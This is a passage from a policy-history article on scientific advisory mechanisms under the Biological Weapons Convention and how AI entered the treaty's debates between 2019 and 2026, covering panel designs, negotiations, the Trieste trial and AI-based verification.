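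The wording of a question matters too. The European Union's scientific advisers begin with a scoping paper to make sure that scientists can reasonably answer what officials want to know. The answer to "Will AI lead to biological attacks?" depends partly on what attackers intend, which a panel of biologists and computer scientists can't determine. The panel could identify the steps in making a virus that software can plan, or the experiments that a customer can order from a cloud laboratory.

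The weak point of a selected panel is its limited range of expertise. About twenty people would have to cover everything from plant disease to toxins, and an AI specialist would compete for a seat with specialists from all the other fields. Five-year terms make this worse. If the Eighth Review Conference had appointed a panel in 2016, its members would have served until 2021. The governments choosing them would probably have had CRISPR in mind and could easily have left out machine learning. A roster or a temporary working group would help, because the panel could then bring in specialists when a subject became important.

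An open group has room for more specialists and gives every government a place. Larger meetings may also help countries to exchange knowledge, which many developing countries want from the treaty. But a government can send whomever it likes, including a diplomat with no technical training, and changing attendance makes it harder to produce useful advice. Guthrie expected a selected panel to need central funding, while in an open group each government would probably pay for its own experts. Poorer countries might then miss discussions of AI that they had a right to attend, because they could not afford to send experts to Geneva. With a selected panel, the difficulty is choosing members fairly. A study of the World Health Organization's advisory committees found that regional balance can reduce expertise in very technical fields, where few people in the world are qualified.

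Either design would need staff to prepare meetings and draft reports. Of the 40 governments that answered UNIDIR's question about support, 17 wanted a full-time scientific post in the secretariat and eight wanted a part-time one. Seven preferred a separate secretariat, and five thought the existing staff of three could manage. Even one new post would be a significant addition for a treaty whose members had cut a meeting short in 2018 because of unpaid contributions.

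Political control is harder to measure. A panel that elects its own chair has some distance from governments, but the regional groups would still choose its members. In an open group, governments would nominate the experts. AI also raises the question of commercial influence, because companies employ many of the people who know the technology best. One of UNIDIR's interviewees thought industry scientists could take part without harming a panel's independence. Of the 39 governments that answered on safeguards, 24 supported requiring participants to declare competing interests.

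The rule for handling disagreement may matter most. Experts differ on how much AI helps someone who lacks laboratory skill, and under the treaty's usual consensus rule a disputed finding can be left out of the report. The Russian text called for consensus but would have recorded minority views if the experts could not reach it. Germany and its partners also wanted reports to set out differences of opinion. Either approach would at least have shown governments what the experts disagreed about.

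A hybrid could combine a small panel that writes the advice with a larger meeting where all countries discuss it. This suits AI better than either design alone, provided that the larger meeting can't block or rewrite the panel's findings, because that power would take away most of the panel's speed.

### The objections of Iran and Cuba

Iran had argued in December 2015 that only an authorised body should monitor scientific advances, that the treaty had not created one, and that members could do so through a new, legally binding agreement. Members had been negotiating a protocol of that kind, with measures to verify compliance, until the talks collapsed in 2001. The OPCW's example partly supports Iran's argument, since its advisory board serves an organisation with the staff and legal powers to act on advice. Iran also objected to Western governments using the "dual use" label to justify refusing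 exports, which gave it another reason to distrust a science review.

The Trench suggests that Iran was the one government in UNIDIR's survey to call a review body "not important". This is a plausible guess, but the survey was anonymous. The few governments that rated a review body as having little or no importance said it was not justified without a verification mechanism, or before members had a body to carry out Article X.

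Cuba made a related argument at MX2 in 2021, that advances in biology showed members needed a binding agreement to strengthen every part of the treaty. BWPP does not record Cuba as opposing scientific advice, and the two aims conflict only if a government refuses the advice until it gets the agreement.

A few days later, Western states replied to this at MX5, the expert meeting on strengthening the treaty. According to Lentzos, several said that the lack of consensus on a protocol should not hold up other improvements. The United States said it would oppose new calls for negotiations that ignored the technical and political problems of 2001. India's reply may carry more weight with developing countries because India itself wanted a binding protocol. Sharma called the absence of a scientific review mechanism "a major gap" and argued that discussions in such a mechanism would promote the exchange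 of knowledge, people and equipment, which would give developing countries a reason to support it.

By September 2021 Iran appeared to be leaving room for a bargain. In its paper, WP.11, it suggested that the review of science had become more extensive since MX2 began, which can be read as an argument that nothing more was needed. But it also mentioned that a cooperation committee might be adopted in parallel with a scientific body. The Non-Aligned Movement wanted such a committee to promote and monitor the sharing of technology under Article X, and to work out procedures for dealing with concerns about prohibited activities. It also wanted a way to settle disputes over Article X and a promise from all the convention's members never to restrict the trade that article covers.

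According to The Trench, members could not agree on all this by the end of the 2022 conference unless the Non-Aligned countries were treating it as an opening bid. The Trench described a smaller exchange as more promising. The United States had suggested a new secretariat post to help with Article X, and a scientific body would also need staff, so each side could get something it wanted. But this exchange could still fail over money. In 2011, Spain had blocked a modest increase in the secretariat's budget at the last moment, despite a common European Union position.

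### The Meeting of States Parties, November 2021

The Meeting of States Parties discussed the results in Geneva from 22 to 25 November. India urged members to draw on the German, Russian, Swiss and American proposals and agree on a mechanism at the Review Conference. Guthrie reports in BWPP's *Consideration of the remaining Meetings of Experts* (2021) that four more States parties spoke on MX2 the next morning, and that one suggestion again linked a scientific body to a cooperation committee.

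That evening the chair, Cleopa Mailu of Kenya, circulated a compilation of the proposals made since 2018 as a "non-paper", a document with no official status. He also circulated a draft of the final report, which was mostly procedural and had gaps for substantive content. Russia submitted its own proposals for the text, which UNODA lists as WP.16. Only the Ninth Review Conference could set up an advisory body, whatever the report contained.

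## AI in the treaty's debates since 2022

In October 2022, the month before the Ninth Review Conference opened, a conference in New Delhi held a session on AI and cyberbiosecurity, which Pauwels had presented together to MX2 three years earlier. Unlike the New Delhi meeting, the Review Conference could bind the treaty's members, and its delegates used that power to move towards an advisory body.

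States parties held the Ninth Review Conference in Geneva from 28 November to 16 December 2022. According to GCSP, a policy centre in Geneva, allegations that some states were doing weapons-related research prevented agreement on the usual article-by-article review. Delegates agreed to set up a Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, open to every State party. The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) sets out its mandate. The group was given seven subjects to discuss, including science, verification and Article X, and 15 days a year from 2023 to 2026 to do so. It works by consensus and reports to the Tenth Review Conference, due in 2027.

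In neighbouring paragraphs, delegates promised to develop a mechanism for scientific advice and another for cooperation under Article X. Iran's paper for MX2 in 2021 had mentioned a similar pairing. The Working Group had to recommend how both mechanisms would operate, so the argument about small panels and open groups moved from MX2 to the Group.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, two days after the conference opened, so excitement over chatbots can't explain why members wanted scientific advice. Most of the designs for providing that advice had been proposed by the end of MX2. The growing attention to AI itself is harder to trace to those meetings.

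### The drug-discovery experiment and the chatbots

In March 2022 Urbina and colleagues published *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, which describes an experiment at a small American company. The company used AI to look for promising drugs and reject toxic ones. To prepare a talk for a Spiez Convergence conference, its scientists had the software look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed about 40,000, including known chemical warfare agents. The scientists did not make any of them.

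The experiment concerned chemistry, and a list of molecules is far from being a weapon. But it gave diplomats a simple example of AI designing harmful things, which Pauwels's slides had mostly lacked. Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi, who co-wrote the paper, also knew the biological treaty well. Lentzos had written about MX2 for SIPRI's yearbook, and Invernizzi worked at Spiez Laboratory. The paper and part of the MX2 discussion thus both originated in the Swiss workshops, and there is no sign that MX2 prompted the experiment.

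ChatGPT and its successors raised a different concern because anyone can use them, whereas Urbina's team were specialists using a specialist tool. In 2019, SIPRI's researchers had expected the need for tacit knowledge to keep most people from developing biological weapons. A chatbot that can explain a procedure and help when something goes wrong may supply some of that knowledge.

### The trial in Trieste

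The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of about 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, tried out an advisory body before governments had agreed on one. It worked with the US National Academies and chose AI as the subject. Its *Exploring possible impact of AI on Biosecurity and International Cooperation* (2024) describes the trial, which followed the hybrid model. An open online meeting on 14 November 2023 was meant to narrow the questions. A smaller group of experts then met in Trieste on 27 and 28 February 2024.

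Thirty-eight people from 32 countries, spanning all five UN regional groups, took part in Trieste, and 20 observers were invited to follow online. Peter McGrath of the partnership chaired the meeting, and Invernizzi was one of four vice-chairs. A scientist from the Pasteur Institute of Iran was among the rapporteurs. Attendance was by invitation, and participants could repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it.

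For the hybrid model, the organisers cited UNIDIR's 2021 study and WP.7, the American paper from the last MX2. This procedural link is the clearest one between MX2 and the later work on AI. The organisers used newer material on AI itself. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, for example, presented a 2023 report on AI and the life sciences she had co-written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security organisation in Washington. Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria showed how South Africans used AI to monitor pests and manage disease, and Gunnar Jeremias of the University of Hamburg discussed how AI relates to the treaty's norms.

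The participants considered two kinds of AI highly relevant to the treaty: large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and biological design tools, which predict or design biological molecules. They singled out protein design as having "immediate relevance", because a tool that helps to make medicines could also help someone design a toxin. Discussion of cyberbiosecurity, the main theme of 2019, was mostly about protecting data and supply chains.

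Participants also discussed reasons for caution. AI produces digital output, and turning a design into a biological agent still takes a laboratory, equipment and skilled people. Models make mistakes without indicating which answers are wrong. Robots still require skill, since somebody has to program and repair them. Nobody had reported a concrete attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI. Some feared that talk of AI would draw attention away from older threats, which might offer an attacker an easier route.

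Two breakout groups each considered how AI might help or harm international cooperation and security. The possible benefits they listed were earlier warning of outbreaks, faster development of vaccines and drugs, and help reviewing the reports that governments exchange to build confidence in one another's compliance. The possible harms were disinformation, including research papers with false data, and tools that could help someone hide illicit work.

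The groups gave conflicting answers on cooperation. AI might narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by making information easier to share, or widen it because the tools take money and expertise to use well. The rapporteurs included both answers and explained that the optimistic one had left out the cost of adopting and maintaining the tools. They also recorded that tight regulation might reduce misuse but limit access to useful tools. The Non-Aligned Movement had made a similar complaint about export controls at MX2.

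The participants suggested a primer on AI for the treaty's members, a process for keeping the subject under continuous review, and a temporary working group on protein design and similar developments, but they did not attempt formal recommendations. The organisers judged the trial a success. It showed that scientists from countries whose governments disagree could produce a common text in two days. It was a weaker test of whether governments could agree, because the organisers chose the participants, nobody needed instructions from their government, and the group left out the recommendations on which governments would be most likely to disagree.

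### The worries of 2019 and the abilities of 2026

The participants in Trieste noted that protein design tools did not yet scale to anything as complex as a virus. But in September 2025 King and colleagues reported, in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, that AI had designed complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked. The developers of the underlying models had left viruses of humans, animals and plants out of the training data. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), the group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, opened its August 2026 meeting with recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature. He spoke of both new security challenges and opportunities for medicine.

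Language models improved as well. OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 per cent of the expert virologists who took the *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025), a set of practical questions about laboratory work. A written test can't establish that a beginner with a chatbot would succeed in the laboratory. But in May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on a new model because it could not rule out that the model would help someone with basic technical training make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution that July.

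The design risk that SIPRI's researchers had treated as theoretical in 2019 was thus less remote by 2026, though the published viruses infect only bacteria. Tacit knowledge had also become a less certain barrier. In the announcement of an August 2026 briefing for delegates, listed by UNODA, the organisers wrote that advanced AI was "beginning to lower the tacit-knowledge and planning barriers" to misuse. This was the organisers' claim and not a finding by the treaty's members, but OpenAI, Anthropic and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory all sent speakers to the briefing.

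Other worries from 2019 have changed less. These advances offer little evidence that a weapon aimed at people with particular genes has become practical, and hospitals and automated laboratories still need protection from intruders. The discussion since 2022 has followed the technology more closely than it has followed Pauwels's briefing. Her list was not wrong about those dangers, but it gave little idea of which subject would dominate seven years later.

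### How the draft mechanism would handle AI

By October 2025 the Working Group had a detailed plan for scientific advice, in an annex to the chair's draft report. The proposed Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism is a hybrid of two bodies. Every State party could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year, and a Reporting Committee of up to 25 experts would meet for six days. Both would work by consensus but include minority views in their reports, an idea from the Russian and German proposals. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could bring in outside specialists. The draft also provided for three dedicated posts in the secretariat, which then had four full-time staff.

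The terms of reference do not mention AI. Elsewhere the chair wrote of "emerging and converging technologies", which resembles the language of the 2019 discussion but could cover almost anything. For AI to be considered, a review conference would first have to agree by consensus on broad themes that include it. The annual Meeting of States Parties could then assign specific topics within those themes. The Review Group would make a first assessment, the Reporting Committee would prepare findings and recommendations, and both would go to the next annual meeting. If everything went smoothly, members could have an answer about a year after assigning a topic. But if the 2027 conference chose themes that did not cover AI, the annual meetings could not assign the subject until after the next review conference, expected in 2032.

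A temporary working group might be quicker. The chair of the mechanism could propose one, and it would go ahead unless a government objected before a deadline. A single government could therefore block the kind of group on protein design that participants in Trieste had wanted.

To get around the delay, biosecurity specialist Cassidy Nelson urged members in UNIDIR's *Panelists' Recommendations* to adopt the annex and make the convergence of AI and the life sciences the mechanism's first broad theme. She argued that developers update their models in weeks, while diplomatic cycles take years. The theme would give the experts a question as soon as they started work. But it would also use some of the only ten meeting days allowed each year, and members concerned about natural disease or access to technology might prefer another theme.

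Nelson also wanted codes of conduct to cover AI engineers, who often have no training in biosecurity, and wanted cloud computing to count as assistance under Article X. Many countries lack the specialised chips that AI needs, so computing time would be useful to them, and the provider could keep control of sensitive models. But a provider can cut off remote access at any time, so countries that already complain of export refusals have reason to want guarantees. Geoffrey Otim, another panelist, proposed common rules for AI design tools that would make riskier functions harder to obtain, together with help for developing countries to use the safeguarded versions.

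UNIDIR and the treaty's secretariat have meanwhile briefed delegates. They invited speakers from the EU's AI Office, the Future of Life Institute, Concordia AI and the University of Cambridge to UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026), an online session on 5 February. The organisers asked for practical ways to manage risk while protecting peaceful uses and Article X. The chair of MX2 recorded a similar balance in 2019, but this balance is common in the treaty's debates, so the resemblance is weak evidence that MX2 shaped the briefing.

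### AI as a means of verification

In September 2025 the American president, Donald Trump, told the UN General Assembly that his government would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". By contrast, most speakers at MX2 who dealt with AI and security had treated AI as something to protect or guard against, though SIPRI's researchers had already suggested that it could help detect engineered organisms.

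Traditional verification relies on lists of dangerous pathogens and on inspections. In *Strengthening compliance and verification under the Biological Weapons Convention* (July 2025), the International Science Council judged both increasingly inadequate. An organism that AI helped to design might not be on any list, and much of the work leading up to it could be done on a computer.

At the Working Group's August 2026 session, the United States and Germany held a side event on AI tools. Its aims were more modest than the president's speech had suggested. According to UNODA, the panel was to discuss practical near-term uses, and other possibilities once models were "more mature" and better data were available. In the negotiations, the American delegation questioned wording on legally binding measures. In February it had tried to limit verification to Article I and to Article II, which requires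 members to destroy or convert any weapons they have. Many other delegations wanted a wider scope.

Research on suitable tools is at an early stage. UNIDIR (2026) reports that a project at two universities in Hamburg is testing an AI model that learns the normal "fingerprint" of a bacterial strain in an industrial process. A deviation might mean that somebody has swapped in a strain that produces something harmful. The researchers want to detect such a swap without exposing a company's confidential methods. Nelson proposed a larger-scale exercise in which governments would use AI to search public information and trade data for signs of a simulated violation. This would be cheaper than a mock inspection, and the October 2025 draft already encourages members to try out verification methods.

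False alarms would be a serious difficulty. Suppose 10,000 facilities do legitimate biological work and five more hide a weapons programme. A tool that caught every violator and wrongly flagged only 2 per cent of the others would still flag about 200 innocent facilities. All the flagged facilities would have to be checked, and the treaty has no inspectors. Participants in Trieste also thought that this kind of monitoring probably could not determine intent. Since the treaty bans agents according to their purpose, AI could at most help governments decide where to look. Members would still have to decide who may look and what counts as an acceptable explanation.

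The draft leaves these questions to yet another working group, on compliance and verification, which would report in time for the Eleventh Review Conference.

### The negotiations in 2026

The Ninth Review Conference had hoped that the Working Group would finish by the end of 2025, but it did not, and members met again in February 2026. They confirmed the size of the Reporting Committee and agreed that the treaty's regular budget should pay for the committee's members to attend. They did not settle who could set up a temporary working group, or whether the annual meeting should have real authority over the mechanism. Guthrie reports this in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

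He also noticed that the delegations had lost much of their experience. Before the 2022 conference, several organisations had worked hard to teach diplomats how scientific advice works. By February 2026, perhaps only a handful of the diplomats in the room had taken part in that teaching. If so few remembered it, the 2019 briefing can hardly have had much direct influence on them.

Progress was faster in August. A small group on science, facilitated by Pakistan, agreed that the Review Group would report to members every year and that review conferences would receive a five-year compilation. The yearly reports allow the annual meetings to discuss developments in AI while they are still recent. But routing reports through the larger Review Group may also let more governments influence the smaller committee's findings, unless the group passes them on unchanged.

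By the end of that session, delegates had formally or informally agreed on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to the secretariat. That figure overstates the progress, because agreement on each paragraph depends on agreement on the whole text. The unsettled parts included the role of consensus, the powers of the annual meeting and restrictions on trade. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions, though the United States also held out on several points. Delegates even argued over the Tianjin guidelines on codes of conduct. The United States wanted to delete the reference, Iran wanted to "take note" of the guidelines, and China would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

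NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reported measurable progress on science but singled out transfer controls as deeply contested. The dispute over Article X could therefore still delay a scientific body whose basic design few governments now oppose. Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who presided over the 2022 conference, told delegates in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding".

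AI had by then become a routine subject around the treaty. Three of the twelve side events in August were mainly about it. In November, *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026) listed AI-enabled risks among current biological threats, alongside threats to agriculture and materiel. The Working Group's tenth session, the last under its mandate, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with five days to finish the report. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that AI and other advances were making it easier to obtain the means to develop biological weapons, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). He noted that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess new science. The Meeting of States Parties, scheduled for 14 to 16 December, is to set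 the dates of the 2027 Review Conference, which would have to approve the mechanism unless members called a special conference first.
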